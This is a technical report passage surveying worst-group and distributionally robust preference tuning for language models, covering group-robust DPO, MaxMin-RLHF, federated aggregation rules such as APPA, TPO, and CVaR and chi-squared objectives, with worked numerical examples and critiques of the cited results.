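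$$\max_g\;-\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_g,y_w)-r(x_g,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The prompt $x_g$ includes a description of the group, such as the name of a country.

They then made the DPO substitution, which puts $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_g)}$ in the place of the reward. The exact reward has a further term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the preferred answer's. This leaves the group-robust DPO objective:

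$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;-\mathbb{E}_{D_g}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big],\qquad h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}$$

The quantity $h_\theta$ measures how far tuning has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

The paper abbreviates group robust preference optimisation to GRPO. Elsewhere, GRPO usually stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same prompt.

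### The weight update

Training is again a game between the parameters and the group weights $\alpha_g$. Let $N_g$ be the number of comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ the total. Each training step has four parts.

1. Pick a group with probability $N_g/N$, then pick one of its comparisons and compute the DPO loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
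3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Move the parameters downhill on this comparison's loss, with the step multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

Before tuning starts, $h_\theta$ is zero for every comparison, so every group has a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The group weights diverge as the model learns some groups' preferences faster than others.

The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for how rarely the algorithm picks a small group. Suppose that two groups supply 95% and 5% of the comparisons, their losses stay at 0.3 and 0.6, and $\eta$ is 0.01. In 100 steps, the algorithm picks the small group about five times and multiplies its weight by $e^{0.12}$ each time, or $e^{0.6}$ overall. It picks the large group about 95 times and multiplies its weight by $e^{0.3}$ overall. If the weights started equal, the small group now has 57% of the total.

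This correction makes the updates noisier because a few comparisons have to represent many. Ramesh and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, as it is when training only the last layer, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The number of steps in their bound grows in proportion to $N$ divided by the size of the smallest group. With two groups, training would need fifty times as many steps when the smaller group supplies 1% of the comparisons as when it supplies half.

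(Where the paper describes the algorithm, it leaves out the minus sign in the DPO loss. Code that copied this line would take weight away from the worst group and teach the model to prefer the rejected answers.)

Ramesh and colleagues also propose a milder objective, which adds $1-\chi$ times an average loss to $\chi$ times the largest group loss. Every group then keeps a minimum weight, as in Papadaki and colleagues' federated method. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how a developer should choose $\chi$.

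### Survey answers from five countries

The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The groups were Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named one of these countries and asked for its people's opinion. The country's most common answer was the preferred response, and a randomly chosen alternative was the rejected one.

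Ramesh and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the most common answers. They then compared ordinary and group-robust versions of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO. Ordinary DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing $h_\theta$ without limit, whereas IPO penalises the squared distance between $h_\theta$ and a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$.

Over five runs, the group-robust version gave the worst-served country lower loss and higher accuracy, and narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these results only in graphs. The test sets were also small. China had 309 questions, a tenth of them for testing, so one question moved its accuracy by about three percentage points.

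The two worst-served groups were 2 and 5, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list of countries. Japan had the most questions (712), and China, which had the fewest, was not among the worst-served. The base model ranked the answers of groups 2 and 5 poorly before preference tuning, so the objective was correcting for difficulty more than for group size.

Ramesh and colleagues found the same distinction in simulated data with two groups. They tested the group-robust objective against a simpler method that weights each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. These fixed weights did almost as well as the group-robust objective when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights had no effect, while the group-robust objective's adaptive weights helped.

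In one of these simulations, group-robust IPO lowered the worst group's loss on new comparisons but chose worse actions for the worst group than ordinary IPO did. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A developer therefore can't assume that a lower worst-group preference loss means better behaviour, even when the simulated preferences contain no mistakes.

### When the model cannot see the group

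Every prompt in the Gemma experiment named the country, so the model could give different answers for Nigeria and Japan. Ramesh and colleagues proved that in this situation the same model maximises both the average reward and the lowest group reward, provided that it can represent any set of answers. It can choose the best answers for each group separately, so helping one costs the others nothing. The worst-group objective then matters only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. (The paper infers that a developer can apply the worst case either to the reward model or to the later reward maximisation and get the same group-robust loss. By its own proof, applying it only to the reward maximisation gives back ordinary DPO.)

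A chatbot often has no information about who is asking. Suppose a question about the safe dose of a medicine comes from group A 95% of the time and from group B, people at risk of harming themselves, 5% of the time. A full answer has a loss of 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A cautious reply has a loss of 0.4 for group A, because it is less useful, and 0.2 for group B. Since the model can't distinguish the groups, it can only vary how often it gives the full answer.

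| Model's behaviour | Cost to A | Cost to B | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers in full | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Always replies cautiously | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Answers in full one time in six | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Sees the group and adapts | 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

A model trained on average loss gives the full answer every time. A model trained on the worst-group objective gives it one time in six, the rate at which the two groups' losses are equal and any change would raise one of them. Compared with average training, this cuts group B's loss by two thirds but raises the mean loss more than sixfold. A model given the user's group as input does far better on both measures, and training with either objective would produce such a model.

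Randomising is also a poor safeguard, because someone who asks the question four times has a 52% chance of getting the full answer at least once. If the developer rules out random replies, the worst-group objective selects the cautious reply for everyone.

Raising group B's weight from 5% to 30% would not change the model's behaviour, because the full answer has the lowest weighted loss as long as that weight is below one third.

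Real conversations usually contain some clue about the user, such as a remark about feeling hopeless. Average training would teach the model to respond cautiously to such a clue only if it were more than 9.5 times as common in group B as in group A. If group B had 20% of the weight, a clue slightly more than twice as common would be enough. Even a modest weight can therefore make a model respond cautiously to weaker signs of danger, but it also makes the model needlessly cautious with group A more often.

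### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues designed an earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, for a model that does not see the group. It fits a separate reward model $r_u$ to each group's comparisons and then trains one language model to maximise the lowest group reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. During training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, updates the language model on that group's reward, and checks again which group is lowest.

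Rewards from different groups are hard to compare. A reward model learns only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of a group's rewards fits its comparisons equally well but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst-off. The developer therefore needs a common zero point for all the groups, such as the reward of a standard refusal. Group-robust DPO avoids this problem because it compares losses, but a group whose annotators often disagree then has a high loss whatever the model does.

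Another difficulty is that a small group supplies few comparisons for its own reward model. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's results got worse as its share of the data fell, and it needed a share of about 20% to come close to the majority's results. With too few comparisons, the language model is trained to maximise a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

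Their remedy is to let groups share part of the reward model. They describe each group's reward parameters as

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

where the columns of the matrix $B$ stand for traits that people may value in an answer, such as brevity or correctness, and $w_u$ states how much group $u$ values each. All the comparisons help to estimate $B$. A small group's own comparisons then only have to determine the few numbers in $w_u$.

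The paper's error bound for separate reward models shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from the group, and its bound for the shared version shrinks with the square root of the number of all comparisons. For a group with 100 of 10,000 comparisons, this would be a tenfold improvement. However, the shared version's bound is too optimistic because, as stated, it would hold even for a group with no comparisons, whose $w_u$ nobody could estimate.

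Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups. In the first task, GPT-2, an early language model, wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive reviews but also preferred them short. In the second task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems. The majority mainly valued brevity, the minority mainly valued step-by-step explanation, and both gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's mean score (higher is better).

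| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the minority's and majority's true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. On reviews, using shared traits helped regardless of how much of the data the minority supplied, and helped most when the minority was smallest. In mathematics, it helped most when the minority supplied 5% of the data, but separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15%, perhaps because the shared traits then restricted the reward model more than they helped it.

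The mathematics results are erratic. MaxMin did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and SharedRep's score fell as the minority's share rose from 1% to 20%. The reported margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out much of the variation between training runs. These comparisons support sharing data between small groups, but because they omit ordinary RLHF with a single reward model, they don't show how much the minority gains from maximising the lowest reward.

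Finding the worst-off group also takes data. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of comparisons guaranteed to be enough grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the worst-off group differs from the next worst-off. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies this number by 16.

### Federated preference tuning

Group-robust DPO and MaxMin-RLHF need everyone's comparisons in one place. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) keeps the comparisons with the groups, each of which acts as one client. The server's language model answers a batch of questions, and the server sends the answers to every group. Each group uses a small model that predicts its members' opinions to score the answers, then returns only the scores. The server combines the scores into a single reward for each answer and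 updates the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The large model never leaves the server, so clients need much less computing power and bandwidth than with Federated Averaging.

The server can combine the scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by giving more weight to groups that have scored low in the past. The last of these, the adaptive rule, is Srewa and colleagues' own proposal.

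Their minimum rule differs from the worst-group objective because it takes the lowest score for each question, and the group with the lowest score can change from one question to the next. Suppose a model scores 0.9 with group 1 and 0.3 with group 2 on one question, and the reverse on another. Both groups average 0.6, but the minimum rule gives the model a reward of 0.3. A model that scores 0.5 with both groups on both questions would get a higher reward, 0.5, although its average is lower for each group.

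This rule also gives each group a veto. That could be useful for safety, because an answer that endangers one group would get a low reward whatever the other groups thought of it. But the rule would also favour replies that no group strongly objects to, and many of those would be refusals.

The 2025 study used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and treated each country in the GlobalOpinionQA surveys as a group. In one task, the model had to rank the answers to a question by popularity. The prompt referred to what "a typical group" would choose and named no country, so the model had to give one ranking for all groups. The table gives Borda scores, in which the model earns points for each answer it puts in the right place, with the top places counting most. Each cell shows the worst group's score, then the average over groups.

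| Reward used in training | Minimum | Average | Maximum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 0.41 / 0.46 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.47 |
| Borda score | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.61 |
| Exact match | 0.41 / 0.49 | 0.44 / 0.53 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.42 / 0.53 |

The minimum rule did worse for the worst group than the average rule in two of the three cases, and worse than the maximum rule in all three. The maximum rule rewards the model for pleasing its best-served country, so it is surprising that it protected the worst-served one better than the minimum rule did. Countries' rankings may overlap so much that any clear training signal helps them all, or the differences may be due to chance. The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score after training on Borda scores as about 0.61, but this is its average score. Its worst-group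 score was 0.45, lower than the average rule's.

The rules gave similar results in the study's other task, where the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer. With one reward, the worst group's error was 0.06 under the minimum, average and adaptive rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule. The adaptive rule may have acted as a plain average for much of the training, because it switches to one whenever a fairness index exceeds 0.9, and this index was about 0.99 for several measures.

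The index measures how similar the groups' scores are and equals 1 when they are identical, even if the model serves every group badly. A high value can therefore hide levelling down.

### APPA

The same researchers refined the adaptive rule in 2026. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99, so that the adaptive weights stay active for longer. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores, in which the latest batch counts for 20%, and sets the weights by

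$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}$$

Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 would receive weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The server then combines the scores $r_g$ of the $K$ groups into the reward $\log\big(\tfrac1K\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\big)$, which behaves much like a weighted average when there are many groups. A group that is doing well still has some influence on the reward, which it would not have under the minimum rule.

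The experiments used three small models, the cross-national survey, and a second survey that asked Americans about political and social questions, with groups such as Protestants, men and people from the South. Each cell in the table again gives the worst group's score, then the average. The "before" column shows the fine-tuned model's scores at the start of reinforcement learning.

| Task, survey and model | Before | Minimum | Average | APPA |
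|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, world: Gemma 2B | 0.779 / 0.786 | 0.808 / 0.834 | 0.812 / 0.839 | 0.843 / 0.861 |
| Shares, world: Llama 3B | 0.781 / 0.785 | 0.801 / 0.826 | 0.802 / 0.826 | 0.834 / 0.848 |
| Shares, world: Qwen 0.6B | 0.724 / 0.730 | 0.786 / 0.810 | 0.706 / 0.726 | 0.809 / 0.824 |
| Shares, US: Gemma 2B | 0.714 / 0.835 | 0.828 / 0.858 | 0.823 / 0.860 | 0.842 / 0.872 |
| Shares, US: Llama 3B | 0.601 / 0.722 | 0.811 / 0.856 | 0.824 / 0.859 | 0.841 / 0.872 |
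| Ranking, world: Gemma 2B | 0.329 / 0.339 | 0.420 / 0.475 | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.461 / 0.511 |
| Ranking, world: Llama 3B | 0.450 / 0.461 | 0.431 / 0.451 | 0.417 / 0.526 | 0.487 / 0.536 |
| Ranking, world: Qwen 0.6B | 0.351 / 0.360 | 0.409 / 0.422 | 0.353 / 0.416 | 0.429 / 0.442 |
| Ranking, US: Gemma 2B | 0.318 / 0.471 | 0.312 / 0.500 | 0.309 / 0.518 | 0.315 / 0.503 |
| Ranking, US: Llama 3B | 0.253 / 0.402 | 0.294 / 0.434 | 0.270 / 0.475 | 0.285 / 0.499 |
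| Ranking, US: Qwen 0.6B | 0.239 / 0.366 | 0.237 / 0.428 | 0.210 / 0.424 | 0.230 / 0.450 |

The minimum rule helped the worst group more than the average rule did in all six ranking tests, but in only two of the five tests on predicting shares. APPA gave the worst group the highest score of the three rules in nine of the eleven tests, and it usually had the highest average as well. One exception was the smallest model's prediction of shares in the US survey, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA 0.780. The paper's headline gain of 28% over the average rule comes from Gemma's ranking of the world survey.

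Reinforcement learning did not always help the worst group. In three of the six ranking tests, the minimum rule left that group slightly worse off than before. On the US survey, Gemma and Qwen also scored slightly lower for the worst group after APPA, although their average scores rose.

These results favour a gradual shift of weight over a strict minimum, in line with the evidence for q-FFL. They have two weaknesses as evidence about people. The targets are opinions that the groups' small models predicted, not the survey answers themselves, and training and testing used the same predictions. If a predictor misjudged a small group, the language model would learn the mistake and score well for repeating it.

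### Group weights alone and with other protections

A preference-tuned model can fail a group because the mix of users changes, because the group's members word their requests differently, or because the training labels misstate what they want. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines protections against all three.

For the mix of groups, they let the weights move a limited distance from the groups' shares of the data, as in a restricted agnostic loss. For wording, they trained the model on slightly altered versions of each prompt's internal representation, chosen to raise the loss. For labels, they assumed that up to a fraction $\rho$ of them could be wrong. If $m$ is the DPO margin, $\beta h_\theta$, the loss becomes

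$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ when $\rho$ is between zero and one half. With $\rho=0.05$, for example, raising the margin above about 2.9 does not reduce the loss further. The limit guards against overconfidence in a few doubtful labels, which a worst-group objective might otherwise amplify.

Jian and Yang tested these protections separately and together on preferences they constructed from a dataset of emotional texts. An algorithm had sorted the texts into six clusters, which served as the groups. The table gives the percentage of worst-group comparisons that each model ranked correctly. "Group weights" is the version with only the first protection, which includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case.

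| Change between training and testing | Qwen 0.5B: DPO | Qwen 0.5B: group weights | Qwen 0.5B: all three | Llama 1B: DPO | Llama 1B: group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 77.27 | 85.12 | 86.19 | 87.02 |
| Mix of groups | 76.15 | 76.76 | 81.65 | 83.44 | 83.39 |
| Wording of prompts | 76.98 | 78.28 | 82.56 | 85.43 | 85.86 |
| Preferences | 78.16 | 79.24 | 82.34 | 81.42 | 81.22 |
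| All of these | 76.40 | 76.11 | 79.94 | 82.61 | 82.90 |

Using only group weights changed the worst group's accuracy by −0.5 to 1.3 points, with an average gain of about a third of a point. Group weights are meant to handle changes in the mix of groups, but they made little difference even in the test where that mix changed. In the same test, using only protection against altered prompts raised the Qwen model's worst-group accuracy to 80.43%, more than four points above DPO.

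Ramesh and colleagues had warned that their objective helps little when groups are similar in size and difficulty, which may be true of clusters of text. Still, the result suggests that a developer should check why a group does badly before giving it more weight. If the model misunderstands how the group's members phrase requests, more varied prompts may help them more than extra weight would.

The size of the smallest group limits this method too. Jian and Yang's bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons from that group, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

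### Harm as the outcome

The scores in these experiments measure agreement with surveys, simulated tastes or the ranking of texts. They don't measure how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones for any group of users, so they can't establish that worst-group preference tuning makes a chatbot safer for a small group.

The same loss could be used for safety if the developer chose the comparisons for that purpose. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that groups could also be kinds of request, such as those that call for help and those that call for a refusal. As a related precedent, they mention 2022 work on RLHF in which Anthropic's researchers weighted comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness differently when training a reward model. Those weights depended on the kind of comparison, not on the user.

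A developer could combine the two ideas by making a separate group for each pairing of user group and kind of request. With seven languages there would be fourteen groups: harmful requests in Bengali, harmless requests in Bengali, and so on. The preferred answer would be a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful reply for harmless ones.

This would also stop the model from lowering its loss by refusing everything. Suppose that 95% of the comparisons concern harmful requests and that the model always favours the refusal by a DPO margin of 3. Its loss is 0.05 on harmful requests and 3.05 on harmless ones. The mean loss falls from 0.693 in the untuned model to 0.20, which is a large improvement under average training, but the worst-group loss rises from 0.693 to 3.05.

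Someone also has to decide which answer is safer for each group, because a group's own preferences are an unreliable guide. A person in a manic episode may prefer a reply that encourages a reckless plan, so labels for these users should come from clinicians or others who can judge the consequences. The objective would then protect the group's safety as experts see it, rather than represent the group's opinions.

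Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment on twelve European languages comes closer to a test of safety because it measured harmful answers, but it compared fixed mixtures of languages and did not adjust their weights during training. Adding group-robust DPO to that comparison, along with harmless requests in every language, would show whether adaptive weights do better than equal ones and whether any improvement comes only from the model refusing more often.

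Such a test would still leave out users whom no label identifies. It would also need free conversation instead of multiple-choice questions, and larger models than those in these worst-group comparisons, which had at most about three billion parameters. The two Llama models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tuned responded differently to the same mixture of languages, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

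## Unknown groups: guarding every subgroup above a minimum size

Group-robust training needs a group label for every example, but some of the users most at risk have no such label. Nobody has recorded who is isolated, in debt or in a manic episode, and the chatbot does not receive this information when it answers. A developer can still choose a minimum group size, as a share $\alpha$ of the data, and train the model to do well on every subset of at least that size. These subsets include any unlabeled group that is large enough.

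### The worst-off fraction of the data

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. For $n$ examples with losses $\ell_i$ and weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{w}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

With 10,000 examples and $\alpha=1\%$, no weight may exceed 1/100. The weighted sum is therefore largest when each of the 100 highest losses gets a weight of 1/100. CVaR is an agnostic loss that treats every example as a client and caps the weight each one can get.

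The bound on a hidden group's loss takes two steps. A group $k$ with $n_k$ examples has a mean loss $L_k$, which is the weighted sum that gives each member $1/n_k$ and everyone else zero. If the group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data, then $1/n_k\le 1/(\alpha n)$, so the maximum already allows for these weights. It follows that

$$L_k(\theta)\le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

A developer who knows only the group's minimum size cannot get a tighter bound, because the hidden group could be exactly the worst 1% of examples.

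An equivalent formula replaces the search over weights with a search over a single threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta)_+\Big\}$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Examples below it have no influence on training.

### The chi-squared version

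Hashimoto and colleagues used a different limit on the weights. Let $r_i=nw_i$ be the ratio of an example's weight to its ordinary weight. Instead of capping each ratio, they limited the average squared distance of the ratios from 1, which is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\frac1n\sum_i(r_i-1)^2\le\rho$$

They proved that a group with a share $\alpha$ of the data is protected if the radius $\rho$ is $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. For $\alpha=1\%$, this is $99^2=9{,}801$. This radius is enough because no ratio needs to exceed $1/\alpha=100$, so each squared distance from 1, and therefore their average, is at most 9,801.

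The result is correct, but the radius is much larger than necessary. To put all the weight on 1% of the examples, the ratio has to be 100 for those examples and 0 for the other 99%. The average squared distance is then

$$0.01\times 99^2+0.99\times 1^2=98.01+0.99=99$$

The same holds in general. The ratios lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1, so the average of $r_i^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$. The average of $(r_i-1)^2$ equals the average of $r_i^2$ minus 1, so it is at most $1/\alpha-1$. A radius of 99 is therefore enough to protect every group of 1% or more, and a radius of 9,801 is enough for groups as small as one example in 9,802.

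The chi-squared objective also has a threshold form:

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\Big(\frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}$$

Training again ignores examples with a loss below $\eta$. Above the threshold, an example's weight grows in proportion to its distance from $\eta$, whereas CVaR gives all such examples equal weight. The factor $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ is 10 for a radius of 99 and about 99 for a radius of 9,801. (The paper prints a constant of about 140, because it combines its radius with a formula for a divergence defined with an extra factor of one half.)

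The size of the radius matters when the data contain errors. Suppose 10,000 conversations include one garbled conversation with a loss of 20, 100 from a hidden group with a loss of 2 each, and 9,899 others with a loss of 0.5 each. The table gives the value of each objective and the share of the total weight that each kind of conversation receives.

| Objective | Value | Garbled | Hidden group | Others |
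|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.52 | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=1\%$ | 2.18 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Chi-squared, radius 99 | 2.96 | 8% | 61% | 31% |
| Chi-squared, radius 9,801 | 19.82 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

All three robust values are at least as high as the hidden group's loss of 2, so every bound holds. But with the larger radius, the model would learn almost entirely from the garbled conversation.

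Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-squared version because it was easy to optimise and outperformed related divergences in their tests. They also suggest setting $\eta$ directly and searching for a good value, so the exact radius matters less in practice. They note that the bound is tight when the members of each group have similar losses, and loose when a few members of a well-served group have very high losses. The objective then focuses on those members, even though their group is doing well on average.

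### When harm is scored 0 or 1

The most natural measure of harm is a count: each conversation either led to harm or did not. Suppose that a share $p$ of all conversations did. If $p$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction includes every harmful conversation, and these make up $p/\alpha$ of it. If $p$ is $\alpha$ or more, the worst fraction contains nothing else. Hence

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min\Big(1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\Big)$$

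as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) show in *Boosted CVaR Classification*. Below its ceiling of 1, CVaR is just the average harm rate multiplied by a constant, so it ranks models exactly as the average does. At the ceiling it does not distinguish between models at all.

The invented chatbot from the start of the report illustrates both cases. A change lowered the overall harm rate from 1.29% to 1.09% but raised the rate in a group with 1% of users from 30% to 40%. With $\alpha=1\%$, CVaR is 1 before and after the change. With $\alpha=5\%$, it falls from 0.258 to 0.218, so the change looks like an improvement, as it did with the average. The bound on the group's harm rate still holds, but with $\alpha=1\%$ the bound is 100%.

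Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) had already proved this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for a broad family of divergences that includes chi-squared. With a 0-or-1 loss, the chi-squared objective reaches its ceiling when $p=1/(1+\rho)$, which is a harm rate of 1% for a radius of 99 and about 0.01% for a radius of 9,801. The result also affects how developers choose settings, because below the ceiling, the trained model with the lowest worst-case error rate is also the one with the lowest average error rate.

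The formula does not hold for graded losses such as cross-entropy, which neural networks train on. Hu and colleagues proved that the problem can persist with these losses too. If the family of models is flexible enough to treat each input separately, robust training has a solution that predicts the same answers as average training. For example, suppose that the right answer is 1 for 90% of examples and 0 for the rest, and that the input does not reveal which. The model gives the answer 1 a probability $u$. Average training leads to $u=0.9$, and CVaR with $\alpha=50\%$ leads to $u=0.8$. Both models predict 1 every time and make the same errors. For any $\alpha$ of 20% or less, the solution is $u=0.5$, which favors neither answer. A more confident model would have high losses on the 10% of examples whose answer is 0, and these would dominate the worst fraction.

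Hu and colleagues showed that, for models of limited flexibility, any solution of the robust problem also satisfies the conditions for a solution when training minimizes the average of a steeper loss, one that rises faster for badly predicted examples. The steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without necessarily reducing its errors on any group.

Their experiments support the theory. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets and measured the error rate under the worst permitted reweighting of known groups (classes or subclasses). In twelve comparisons, robust training without group labels beat average training twice, tied once and did worse nine times. Robust training on the known groups beat average training eleven times. Hu and colleagues conclude that the developer has to restrict the weights by tying examples together in groups. Without labels, the developer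 would have to guess who belongs in each group.

### Grading harm by repeated sampling

A chatbot usually samples its replies, so the same prompt may get a harmful reply on one attempt and a safe one on the next. A developer could therefore sample many replies to each prompt and use the harmful share as the loss. Suppose every prompt from the small group had a 30% chance of a harmful reply and every other prompt had a 1% chance. CVaR with $\alpha=1\%$ would then be 0.30. After the change it would be 0.40, and the objective would reject the new model. This works only if the risk is spread over the group's prompts. If 30% of them always led to harm and the rest never did, the losses would again be 0 or 1.

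Zhai and colleagues used the same principle to train better classifiers. A single classifier with 90% accuracy has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha=10\%$. If a system instead picks at random among five such classifiers, and at least four of them are right on every example, no example has more than a 20% chance of error and CVaR falls to 0.2. The expected number of errors stays the same, so this spreads harm more evenly without reducing it. Random replies are also a poor safeguard when a user can ask again.

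### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned with what happens to a hidden group over time. In their model, the number of users $N_k$ in group $k$ changes from round to round according to

$$N_k^{(t+1)}=N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(L_k)+b_k$$

where $b_k$ is the number of new users and $\nu(L_k)$ is the share of existing users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises. If the loss stays constant, the group settles at $b_k/(1-\nu(L_k))$ users.

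One group almost disappeared in their simulation because the share of users who leave each round equals their group's error rate. Each group gains 1,000 users per round, and the best classifier for one group is only 50% accurate on the other. A group with a 50% error rate therefore settles at 2,000 users, while a group with no errors keeps growing and has about 500,000 after 500 rounds. The badly served group is then only 0.4% of users, even though equal numbers of people from each group try the service.

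Equal treatment may not last even when the groups start out equal. In another of the paper's examples, a model must output one number for two groups whose ideal values are −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance from a user's ideal, and the share of users who stay is $e^{-L}$. With equal groups, average training gives 0, which is fair to both. If the split becomes 51 to 49, the number shifts slightly towards the larger group, a larger share of the smaller group leaves, and the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round.

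Robust training limits the worst group's loss each round, which can stop the decline. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a group stays above the minimum share if its loss is low enough in every round. For instance, suppose two groups gain equal numbers of new users and neither ever keeps more than 90% of its existing users. Each will remain above 20% of the total if it keeps at least 75% of its users per round. In the simulation, accuracy in the worse-served group stayed at about 80% with the chi-squared objective, and was still 75% when that group made up 1% of the data. The training used a graded loss, so the 0-or-1 result did not apply directly. The researchers admit that a developer could hardly check the theorem's conditions on a real service.

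They also tested the method with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems, which predict each word from the one before, on 366,361 tweets that a classifier had labeled as African-American English or Standard American English. Each crowd worker retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use it again. From 1,000 such responses, the researchers estimated how satisfaction and retention would change over time. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with the chi-squared objective and 3.7 with average training, and the share of users who stayed was 0.85 instead of 0.7. For the majority dialect, the chi-squared objective did slightly worse on both measures.

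This is one of the few results in the field based on people's own judgments instead of accuracy. However, the workers typed assigned tweets and did not necessarily speak the dialect, and nobody actually returned or left over several rounds. Users of the minority-dialect system were even more satisfied than those of the majority one, apparently because they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not match satisfaction exactly. Satisfaction with a typing aid is also very different from safety, and Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the group it protects may not have historically suffered discrimination.

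### Federated training without group labels

In federated learning, a hidden group may be spread over many clients, and no client can tell from its own data which examples are among the worst overall. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, solved this by having all clients share the threshold $\eta$. Their objective also keeps some weight $\mu$ on the average:

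$$\min_\theta\;(1-\mu)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)+\mu\,\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)$$

With $\mu=1$ this is average training, and with $\mu=0$ it is pure CVaR. Pure CVaR ignores every loss below the threshold, so it allows needless levelling down, which a small positive $\mu$ prevents.

The shared threshold matters because bad results may be concentrated in a few places. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients, and the loss is 1 for a fifth of the first hospital's patients and 0 for everyone else. With $\alpha=10\%$, the worst tenth of all patients are all in the first hospital, and their mean loss is 1. If each hospital instead used its own worst tenth, the mean losses would be 1 and 0, and their average would be 0.5, half the mean loss of the worst tenth overall.

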